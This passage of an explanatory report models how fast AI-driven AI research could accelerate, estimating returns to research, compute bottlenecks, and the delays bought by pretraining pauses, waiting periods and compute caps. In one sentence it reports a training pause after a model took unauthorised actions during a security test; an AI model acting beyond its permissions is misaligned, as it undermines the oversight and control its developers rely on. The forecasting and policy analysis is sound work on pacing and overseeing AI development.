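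The paper's scenarios run to 2035, so the 10,000-fold figure could still turn out right. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) has three scenarios for that year, and even the lowest, 10^31.4 FLOP, is about 50,000 times the training compute of Grok 4. The highest is close to the thermodynamic limit for ordinary computing at room temperature, and extrapolating a trend doesn't account for such physical limits.

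### Power for inference and room for better algorithms

The paper sets no separate limit on inference compute and assumes that it, too, grows 10,000-fold, which is the hardest number in the table to believe. Epoch AI reports that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, or 29-fold over ten years. At that rate, running 10,000 times as much compute would take about 350 times the power. Starting from 30 gigawatts, that is more than 10,000 gigawatts, compared with total US generating capacity of about 1,200. Chips could improve faster, or AI could speed up the construction of power plants, but neither belongs in a scenario without a feedback loop.

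MacAskill and Moorhouse compare AI with the human brain to estimate how much further algorithms could improve. A human brain does roughly 10²⁴ FLOP by adulthood. If a model needed 10²⁹ FLOP of training to match a person, it would learn 100,000 times less efficiently, and they think algorithms could eventually become much more efficient than the brain. If human-level AI needed only 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, algorithms could improve just 3,000-fold before they matched the brain.

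### An illustrative projection

The table below projects research effort for the ten years from the end of 2025, without a feedback loop and with a constant share of inference going to research. The values are illustrative. Research effort is

$$E = C \times (T \times A \times P)^{\gamma}$$

where each letter stands for growth over the decade: $C$ for inference compute, $T$ for training compute, $A$ for algorithmic efficiency and $P$ for post-training. The exponent $\gamma$ is the exchange rate between training and inference, 0.5 under the square-root rule.

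| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | 100 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Training compute | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10 | 150 | 2,250 |
| Post-training, at equal answer length | 1 | 7.6 | 58 |
| Exchange rate $\gamma$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AI research effort | 800 | 530,000 | 3 × 10¹² |
| Average growth per year | 1.9-fold | 3.7-fold | 18-fold |

The values for inference compute correspond to about 100, 520 and 2,600 gigawatts of power for AI. The central value for algorithms keeps the paper's ratio of 5.4-fold for each tenfold rise in training compute. Post-training contributes nothing in the low case, a 1.5-fold gain each year for five years in the central case, and the same yearly gain for all ten years in the high case. The low exchange rate is roughly the one implied by the hardware-adjusted fall in prices of 3.2-fold a year, if effective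 training compute has been growing 40-fold.

The central result is far below both 25-fold and 75-fold a year, mainly because growth slows as the decade goes on. The extremes in the table are not a sensible range, since five separate inputs would all have to be at the same end. Moving one input at a time from low to high, with the others at their central values, is more useful.

| Input changed from low to high | Research effort rises by a factor of |
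|---|---|
| Post-training | 7.6 |
| Training compute | 10 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 15 |
| Inference compute | 25 |
| Exchange rate | 17,000 |

The exchange rate matters far more than any other input because it acts on the logarithms of three factors. A forecaster who wants a narrower range should refine that number first. Post-training matters least here, but only because its high value comes from the equal-length estimates. If post-training gains instead multiplied by three every year for ten years, rather than reaching the central total of 7.6, the result would be 88 times as large.

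### Errors that move together

Suppose the exchange rate is 0.5 and the low and high values of the other four factors mark a 90% range. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel. In logarithms, the distances from the central value combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

$$h = \sqrt{h_C^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(h_T^2 + h_A^2 + h_P^2\right)}$$

With base-10 logarithms, the four distances are 0.70, 1, 1.18 and 0.88, so $h$ is 1.13, or a multiplier of 13.5. The range for research effort is about 40,000 to 7 million. If every pair of factors has a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier rises to 58 and the range widens to between 9,000 and 31 million. If all the errors are perfectly correlated, the range is 3,200 to 90 million.

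Some correlation is almost certain, because training and inference use the same chips, power stations and investors' money, so a shortage would affect both. Algorithmic progress may slow too. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model it as depending on the compute that companies spend on experiments, with new ideas getting harder to find. After a short adjustment, algorithmic efficiency grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth also halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Using OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, they find that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. Their model assumes that research labour is never the bottleneck, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. If the model included labour,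 algorithmic progress would slow less as long as the supply of researchers kept growing.

Errors in estimates of past compute growth and algorithmic progress can offset each other, because researchers often infer algorithmic progress from the improvement that compute doesn't explain. If total progress was 13.5-fold and compute really grew fourfold instead of 4.5-fold, algorithms must have improved about 3.4-fold instead of threefold. The product of the two may therefore be better known than either factor. That helps only while both trends continue, because forecasting the effect of a compute slowdown requires knowing how much each factor contributed.

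Errors can also persist from one year to the next. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest data centre grows 3.3-fold a year. To see how much errors in its data mattered, it randomly varied the data 1,000 times and refitted the trend each time, and 90% of the results fell between 2.3- and 5.1-fold. Capacity projected at the top of that range is 2.2 times capacity projected at the bottom after one year, and about 2,900 times after ten years at a constant rate, because a mistaken growth rate is wrong in the same direction every year. If each year's growth varied independently over the same range, the ratio after ten years would be only about 12, because years of high and low growth would partly offset each other.

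When ranges are wide, the average outcome also differs from the typical one. With correlations of 0.5 and normally distributed errors in the logarithms, the mean of the illustrative projection is about 21 times its median. A few enormous outcomes pull the mean up, so a forecaster who reports it without its range is mostly describing those outcomes.

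## From research effort to the speed of AI progress

Tripling research effort usually less than triples the rate of discovery, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and each discovery leaves fewer easy ones for later. The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard equation for this in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Tadepalli writes it as

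$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $dA/dt$ the speed at which it improves, $R$ research effort, and $\delta$ a constant that sets the scale. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how well research can run in parallel. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if it is 0.75, progress speeds up 1.7-fold. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With research effort held constant, each 1% rise in the level of technology lowers its growth rate by about $\beta$%.

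Technology can grow at a constant rate only if $R^{\lambda}$ rises as fast as $A^{\beta}$. On such a steady path

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_R$$

where $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the logarithmic growth rates of technology and research effort. Raising the yearly growth of research effort from 25-fold to 75-fold therefore speeds up technological growth by ln 75 / ln 25 = 1.34, or about a third.

Technology takes time to reach the steady path, and the difference is larger until it does. MacAskill and Moorhouse set $\lambda$ at 0.75 and $\beta$ at 2.4, based on estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015. With these values, if human research grows 4% a year, technology grows 1.25% a year. The table shows the equation's solutions for the same values when total research effort starts at today's level and grows at three different rates. The 8-fold rate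 comes from "Converting better models into AI research labour", where it is the central figure for copies of fixed ability.

| Yearly growth of research effort | 8-fold | 25-fold | 75-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of technology after one year | 6% a year | 13% a year | 30% a year |
| Growth rate of technology in the long run | 1.9-fold a year | 2.7-fold a year | 3.9-fold a year |
| Time to make a century's progress at the old rate | 4.4 years | 3.0 years | 2.4 years |

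After one year, 75-fold growth produces three times as much research effort as 25-fold growth, and technology improves about twice as fast. The gap in speed then narrows, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. With 75-fold growth, a century of progress arrives about seven months earlier. The long-run rates would require effort to keep growing at the same pace for years, which is unlikely for the reasons given in "Projecting over several years with ranges and limits".

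### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. To make progress ten times as fast immediately, effort has to jump by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, or 21.5. To keep it ten times as fast, effort then has to grow 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. Without the initial jump, effort has to roughly double every year, which multiplies it by about 1,000 over the decade.

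At 25-fold a year, research effort would grow 600-fold in two years. The same growth would take 18 months at 75-fold a year and just over three years at 8-fold. Even the paper's conservative scenario, in which research effort grows ten million-fold over the decade after human parity, gives about three hundred years' worth of progress. The gain from post-training therefore has very little effect on whether AI could drive a century of progress in a decade.

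The speed of progress depends much more on whether thinking can replace everything else that research needs. Drug trials take time, physicists need accelerators, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. They also argue that abundant AI thinking would make experiments more productive, because it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best ones and analysing the results. They expect strong incentives to build more laboratories, staffed at first by people whom AI might direct and later by robots. They add that AI researchers could be experts in many fields at once.

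The point about averages is weaker than it looks. They acknowledge in a footnote that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when its productivity rises, so rapid progress in a few fields may do less for the whole than a simple average suggests.

They also estimate the effect of a shortage of equipment. Labour makes up about 70% of American spending on research and development, so they give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs 0.3. If physical inputs don't grow at all, the initial jump in thinking has to be 3.7 times as large, and thinking then has to grow 43% faster (57% a year instead of 40%). Over the decade, that requires about 12 times as much thinking as would otherwise be needed. They use a factor of ten, which raises the requirement from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

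Under this formula, extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, though at a worsening rate. In another footnote they try a less favourable formula, in which AI researchers start with the work that is easiest to do in parallel and the speed of progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times as much effort makes progress about 13 times as fast. That is just enough for a century of progress in a decade, but the calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". If research works like this, a fixed tenfold allowance is too small.

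### When AI improves its own software

The calculations so far assume that research effort grows because of something outside the equation. In a software feedback loop, better software itself makes research effort grow. Many inventions help their own inventors a little. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, which must have saved Xerox's engineers some time, though the feedback loop was far too weak to sustain itself.

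In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain when a feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate progress. They imagine one AI researcher that writes a paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and if that pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, but in practice physical limits would stop the process at some point.

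The returns to research, $r$, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Ignoring duplicated effort, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, $r$ is 0.63, and if it takes one and a half times as many, $r$ is 1.7. Even an $r$ below one can give fast progress for a while. With an $r$ of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold within a year.

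In Jones's equation, $r$ equals $\lambda/\beta$. For the whole economy, $r$ is 0.75 / 2.4, or 0.31, so a software explosion requires returns about three times higher in AI research than in technology generally.

### Estimates of the returns

The simplest way to estimate $r$ is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this method with more elaborate statistical ones. One of its cases is Stockfish, a chess program that now needs much less computation to reach a given playing strength because its developers have improved it steadily since 2013. The paper's central estimate of $r$ for computer chess is 0.83.

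Erdil and colleagues have more trouble measuring research effort than efficiency. For Stockfish, effort could mean the number of people working on leading chess engines or on all game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower measure usually grows faster, which makes $r$ look smaller. Researchers may also have had growing amounts of compute for experiments, which a headcount leaves out. Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of effort fitted the data significantly better than assuming effort had no effect.

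Eth and Davidson start from similar estimates of $r$ for several kinds of software: 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data RL needs, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. None of these estimates includes post-training of language models. They think post-training and methods that make models think faster could raise $r$ by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities could raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess is that $r$ is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing, because researchers then couldn't keep running more and larger experiments.

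Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, work through the adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | Resulting $r$ |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training efficiency only | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds a factor of 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware at which to find easy improvements | 1.7 |
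| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Their final range for $r$ is 0.4 to 3.6. Without the factor of 1.45 for post-training, the other steps would give an $r$ of about 0.8, so this one guess moves the median from a value at which progress fizzles out to one at which it explodes. They give no calculation for the factor, and say only that post-training gains could be large but might diminish steeply while the base model stays the same.

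The earlier estimates of post-training gains allow a rough check on the 1.45-fold increase in $r$. If the same researchers improve pretraining algorithms threefold a year and also improve post-training, that increase corresponds to a post-training gain of $3^{0.45}$, or 1.6-fold a year. The equal-length gains of 1.1- to 1.5-fold would put the final $r$ between 0.9 and 1.1, and the full threefold gain would put it at 1.6. The equal-length figures are the better choice when the stock of chips is fixed.

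Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after a company has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much labour. Their simple formula gives labour and compute equal weight and treats additional copies as less useful than additional speed. Software progress becomes only about 15 times as fast under this formula, and tripling the number of copies speeds it up by a factor of 1.4. After looking at surveys of researchers and other evidence, they choose an initial speed-up of 2- to 32-fold, with a median of 8.

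They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, including gains from more compute. They describe the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They estimate that software can improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, and how far it can improve is one of the biggest uncertainties.

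Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate $r$ for language models directly. They first measure research effort by the number of published papers. Tadepalli reports that this gives central estimates of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. But a count of language papers leaves out ideas the field borrows from elsewhere. The transformer, for instance, connects its layers in a way that owes much to work on vision.

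For their second estimate, they measure effort by the growth of staff and compute at OpenAI. Training efficiency grew about 1.1 log points a year, compute 1.3 and staff 0.85. Compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so

$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96.$$

This estimate leaves out post-training and assumes that software has improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up progress. It also leaves out academic research, which OpenAI benefits from. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise $r$.

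| Estimate | Central $r$ | Range | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | does not apply |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | not included |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models, by papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | not included |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models, by staff and compute | 0.96 | none given | not included |
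| Eth and Davidson, hardware growing | none given | 1 to 4 | included, within a factor of up to 2 |
| Eth and Davidson, hardware fixed | none given | 0.5 to 2 | included, within a factor of up to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | included as a factor of 1.45 |

Ho and Whitfill's figures all come from years when compute was growing. In a software explosion, AI labour grows but compute doesn't. If labour contributes a third of research input and compute the rest, $r$ falls to a third of its measured value, which puts all their central estimates below one. Adding a threefold yearly gain from post-training would double the growth of efficiency and so double $r$. With both adjustments, an estimate of 0.96 would become 0.64 and one of 1.89 would become 1.26. A 1.5-fold yearly gain would leave both below one.

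Davidson and Houlden cut $r$ by only a quarter for the same reason. They argue that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies can't run more of these than before because the biggest runs have grown too. If so, past progress didn't depend on a growing number of large experiments, and holding compute fixed reduces $r$ by less. The right correction depends on whether researchers can make up for missing compute with better ideas.

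### Whether labour can replace compute

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If $\sigma$ is above one, abundant AI labour can largely replace scarce compute. If it is below one, the shortage of compute eventually limits progress, however many AI researchers there are. Ho and Whitfill's threefold cut assumes $\sigma$ is exactly one.

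Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate $\sigma$ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the estimate depends on how strongly the companies responded by using more compute per employee.

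In the baseline version, research input depends on labour and total compute for experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution between them, $\sigma$, is 2.58, which means that they substitute for each other easily. The other version replaces total compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate is then −0.10. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers doesn't help at all without more experiments.

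If $\sigma$ is above one, an explosion requires $\lambda$ to exceed $\beta$, which is the same as $r$ being above one. If $\sigma$ is below one, an explosion requires $\beta$ to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data on research compute are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The breakdown in "Dividing compute among training, experiments and running models" suggests that OpenAI spent far more on research than on final training runs, with $4.5 billion for experiments and other R&D against $0.5 billion for those runs. The fixed ratio especially weakens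 the estimate based on large experiments, because it makes the number of such experiments constant by assumption. The result therefore reflects only how staff numbers moved with relative prices, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it "could be badly wrong". Their baseline estimate has better data but doesn't account for experiments having to grow along with the models.

Even if $\sigma$ is below one, software progress could accelerate a lot before compute became the limit. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula with a $\sigma$ of about 0.83, under which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. That ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity $\sigma$. If labour and compute have equal weight, the ceiling is 32-fold at 0.83 but only twofold at 0.5.

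Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical analysis of existing data would add little. They propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover, or testing whether algorithms found in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies could afford tests at the largest scale.

### Efficiency and capability

In all these estimates, extra copies can make up for a lack of ability. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work a unit of inference compute does on tasks AI can already perform. Capability is the share of tasks AI can perform at all. The tasks complement each other, so a lot of work on one only partly makes up for a lack of work on another.

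A software explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster but humans still slow down the rest, while capability gains alone leave the same amount of AI labour to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli's model also shows how much more research capacity 75 units of AI effort would provide than 25, where one unit is the effort of all the human researchers. The table shows total capacity as a multiple of what the humans could do alone, using Tadepalli's baseline elasticity of 0.61 between tasks.

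| Share of tasks AI can do | 25 units of AI effort | 75 units of AI effort | Unlimited AI effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 24 | 56 | 366 |
| 99% | 26 | 76 | about 134,000 |

Tripling AI's effort adds about 10% to research capacity when AI can do half of the tasks, and almost triples capacity when it can do 99% of them. The extra copies from a threefold post-training gain therefore add little until AI can do most of the tasks, unless the gain also lets AI do new ones.

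Tadepalli defines a return for each kind of progress, and both returns have to exceed one for an explosion:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

The return on efficiency, $r_E$, is the growth rate of efficiency, $g_\nu$, divided by the growth rate of research effort, $g_R$. Efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year and research effort, measured by staff at leading AI companies, grows by 0.86, so $r_E$ is 1.07.

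The return on capability, $r_C$, takes more steps to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. That length is the time horizon METR measures, which grows at $g_h = 1.93$ log points a year. Software accounts for a share $s = 46\%$ of this growth, and compute accounts for the rest. The parameter $k$ describes how working time is distributed over long tasks. At its baseline value of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the remaining human work. The elasticity between tasks is $\sigma$.

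The return is 3.45, so capability is improving more than fast enough. Each doubling of cumulative research shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by a factor of 2.5 and raises the ceiling on research capacity about 11-fold. But the value of $k$ is based on just 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. At the low end of Tadepalli's range for $k$, 0.52, the return falls to about 1.4. It would also be about 1.4 if tasks could not substitute for each other at all, and about 0.5 with both changes.

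Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from ranges that reflect the published evidence.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Efficiency and capability both improve fast enough | 49% |
| Only capability does | 37% |
| Only efficiency does | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for the return on efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for the return on capability. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor. The finding that efficiency has the lower return, which holds in 80% of draws, is more robust. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

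The figure of 0.92 is the natural log of the 2.5-fold yearly gain from "Converting better models into AI research labour". The 3.2-fold gain on science questions gets half the weight in that estimate. The other half is split equally among pretraining efficiency, image recognition, and an estimate of only 1.1-fold a year for algorithms whose benefits don't depend on scale. Using the science figure alone would give a return of 1.36. The full range of hardware-adjusted price falls, from 1.4- to 8.7-fold a year, would give returns from 0.4 to 2.5.

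The science figure already includes post-training, but the other three estimates don't. Adding a threefold yearly gain to the average would raise the return on efficiency from 1.07 to 2.35, well above the threshold, but much of the increase would come from counting the same progress twice. The return on capability also includes post-training, since METR tests finished models.

The estimate of growth in research effort is probably less reliable than its 11% share of the uncertainty suggests. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading companies and allows it to vary only between 0.64 and 1.15 log points a year. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. If sector-wide staff growth is the right measure, the return on efficiency is above four. Staff growth is also measured over a different period, mainly since late 2022, whereas the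 science figure covers April 2024 to November 2025 and the other efficiency estimates cover roughly a decade from 2012.

Tadepalli also lists several limitations of the model. It includes the inference compute that runs AI researchers, but not the compute for training or experiments. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient at that task. It also assumes some tasks always remain for humans, so it can't describe fully automated research. The omission of compute for experiments could matter most. If large experiments are as indispensable as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, a shortage of compute would end the acceleration even in the 49% of draws where efficiency and capability both improve fast enough.

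## Estimating the effect of a pause, a cap or a reallocation of compute

A projection that keeps its inputs separate can also estimate what happens when a company or government holds one of them back. Take inference compute growing 2.5-fold a year, training compute 4.5-fold, algorithmic efficiency threefold and post-training 1.5-fold (the upper equal-length estimate). Under the square-root rule, AI research effort then grows by a yearly factor of

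$$2.5 \times \sqrt{4.5 \times 3 \times 1.5} \approx 11.$$

A limit removes or shrinks some of these terms.

| What stops | Growth of AI research effort per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11-fold |
| Growth of training compute | 5.3-fold |
| The same, if half of the algorithmic gain depends on scale | 4.0-fold |
| All progress in pretraining, while post-training continues | 3.1-fold |
| All progress in training | 2.5-fold |

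Research effort keeps growing even in the last row. A training pause limits how capable each AI researcher is, but companies keep installing chips that can run more copies of existing models. A company that had split its compute evenly between training and inference could also double the number of copies once by using its training chips to run models.

The table leaves out feedback. If the AI researchers are weaker or fewer, algorithms also improve more slowly, which slows the next generation of models.

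### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has built a model that includes this feedback. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes its main inputs as compute, labour and data. They interact in a loop:

1. Human and AI coders turn ideas into experiments, which compete for a limited supply of compute.
2. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments, determines how much the project learns from each one.
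3. The results raise software efficiency, but each further gain takes more research.
4. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute.
5. More effective compute produces AI with better coding ability and better taste, which speeds up the first two steps.

The model tracks when AI reaches certain milestones. An Automated Coder can replace a project's whole coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human's research taste, so it can automate AI research completely. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work, and could automate nearly all white-collar work. The forecasters say their translation from research ability to these general abilities is very rough.

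The model estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which already include the effects of post-training. Its description includes no separate factor for post-training, and gains from post-training count as part of software progress. This avoids the double counting that affects the 75-fold projection, but makes the model less suitable for studying a policy that limits pretraining and leaves post-training alone.

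In most of the simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress towards human-level AI. Once AI can do all the coding, getting better at it matters less and less because experiments have to wait for compute. Whether progress then accelerates depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the forecasters describe the rest as intuitive guesses.

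### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. But he thinks developers need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he had argued that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up with the models' capabilities.

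The passage on the delay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives more specific reasons. Anthropic wanted better security for the new model's weights (the trained values a thief would need) and better alignment, so that the model reliably behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision, unlike the pauses that Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* in September. Anthropic had then stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by a model during a security test, and OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks.

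Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He intends this to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days.

### What the model predicts

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) does the same for a cap on the share of compute that a company may use for capabilities research, which includes training, experiments and the AI agents that help with them.

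| Measure | Milestone delayed | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, with research continuing | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
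| 15% cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | about a year |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental model improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The ranges around the medians are wide.

The six-week delay sets research back by only two or three days because nearly everything else continues. Researchers keep running experiments and improving post-training, and the training run benefits from that work when it starts. If effective compute for pretraining grows 13.5-fold a year, a run that starts six weeks late can use about 1.35 times as much of it. The company does lose the new model's help during those six weeks. Losing two or three days out of 42 means that research would be about 5% to 7% slower without that help.

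Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. One possible reason is that it calculates effective compute by multiplying past training compute by today's software efficiency. This implies that a new algorithm immediately improves existing models, when a developer has to train again to benefit. The estimate covers only the training delay, but a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

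Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, since a company can lose a good part of its lead over a competitor while dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise.

### Why a wait can cost more than its own length

The 14-day wait is a third as long as the pretraining delay but costs far more time, because it applies to every new model. Let $x$ be the capability of the best model and $v(x)$ the speed of progress when researchers can use that model. With a wait of length $L$, they have to use one whose capability is about $x - Lv$. For a short wait, the time needed for a small step $dx$ is then

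$$\frac{dx}{v(x-Lv)} \approx \frac{dx}{v} + L\,\frac{dv}{v}.$$

Adding up the extra time gives a total delay of

$$L \times \ln\frac{v_{\text{end}}}{v_{\text{start}}}.$$

The delay therefore depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. A 14-day wait delays progress by 14 days if progress becomes 2.7 times as fast, and by 28 days if it becomes 7.4 times as fast. These happen to match the two delays in the table, although the AI Futures Model is more complicated than this formula. The longer wait causes a somewhat smaller delay in proportion (3.5 months is 1.8 times 60 days, and 5 months is 1.7 times 90 days), as expected, because the approximation overstates the effect when $L$ is large.

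The formula also shows that waiting periods do little at first, because using an older model hardly matters while AI barely accelerates research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, describes this as an advantage, because the policy has its largest effects if progress becomes very fast and therefore more dangerous. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development should also find the policy easier to accept, since on their view it would barely slow research.

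### What a cap does

A cap takes effect immediately. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and trains on the output of another 2%, so 66% counts towards the cap. A 15% cap would require a 4.4-fold cut. The figures are illustrative, and a company that used only half its compute for research would need a 3.3-fold cut.

How much slower research becomes depends on who does it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

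$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

If labour stays the same, a 4.4-fold cut in compute about halves the rate of software progress. But AI agents run on the same research compute. If they did all the work and their number also fell 4.4-fold, progress would be 4.4 times slower. A cap therefore slows progress more as AI takes over more of the research.

Capping research at 15% of a company's compute doesn't reduce the long-run growth of research compute. If the company's total compute grows three- to fourfold a year, research compute will return to its old level after 13 to 16 months, which roughly agrees with the model's estimate of a year's delay. To keep research compute from growing, a regulator would have to lower the cap every year.

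Caps and waiting periods therefore slow different stages. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps but would ideally combine the two to get both an immediate and a lasting slowdown. They were replying to Evan Hubinger, who favours blocking the use of new models inside companies. *How to pace the US frontier* notes that any constant cap adds most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. Time gained later would be worth more, because the risks would be higher and stronger AI could help with safety research.

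Moving compute to safety research slows capabilities only if the compute comes from capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can also take compute from serving customers, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. The comparison depends on assumptions about how much extra compute improves safety, which nobody has measured. It still shows that delay and risk reduction are separate quantities, and the AI Futures Model's estimates here cover only delay.

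### Checking how companies use their compute

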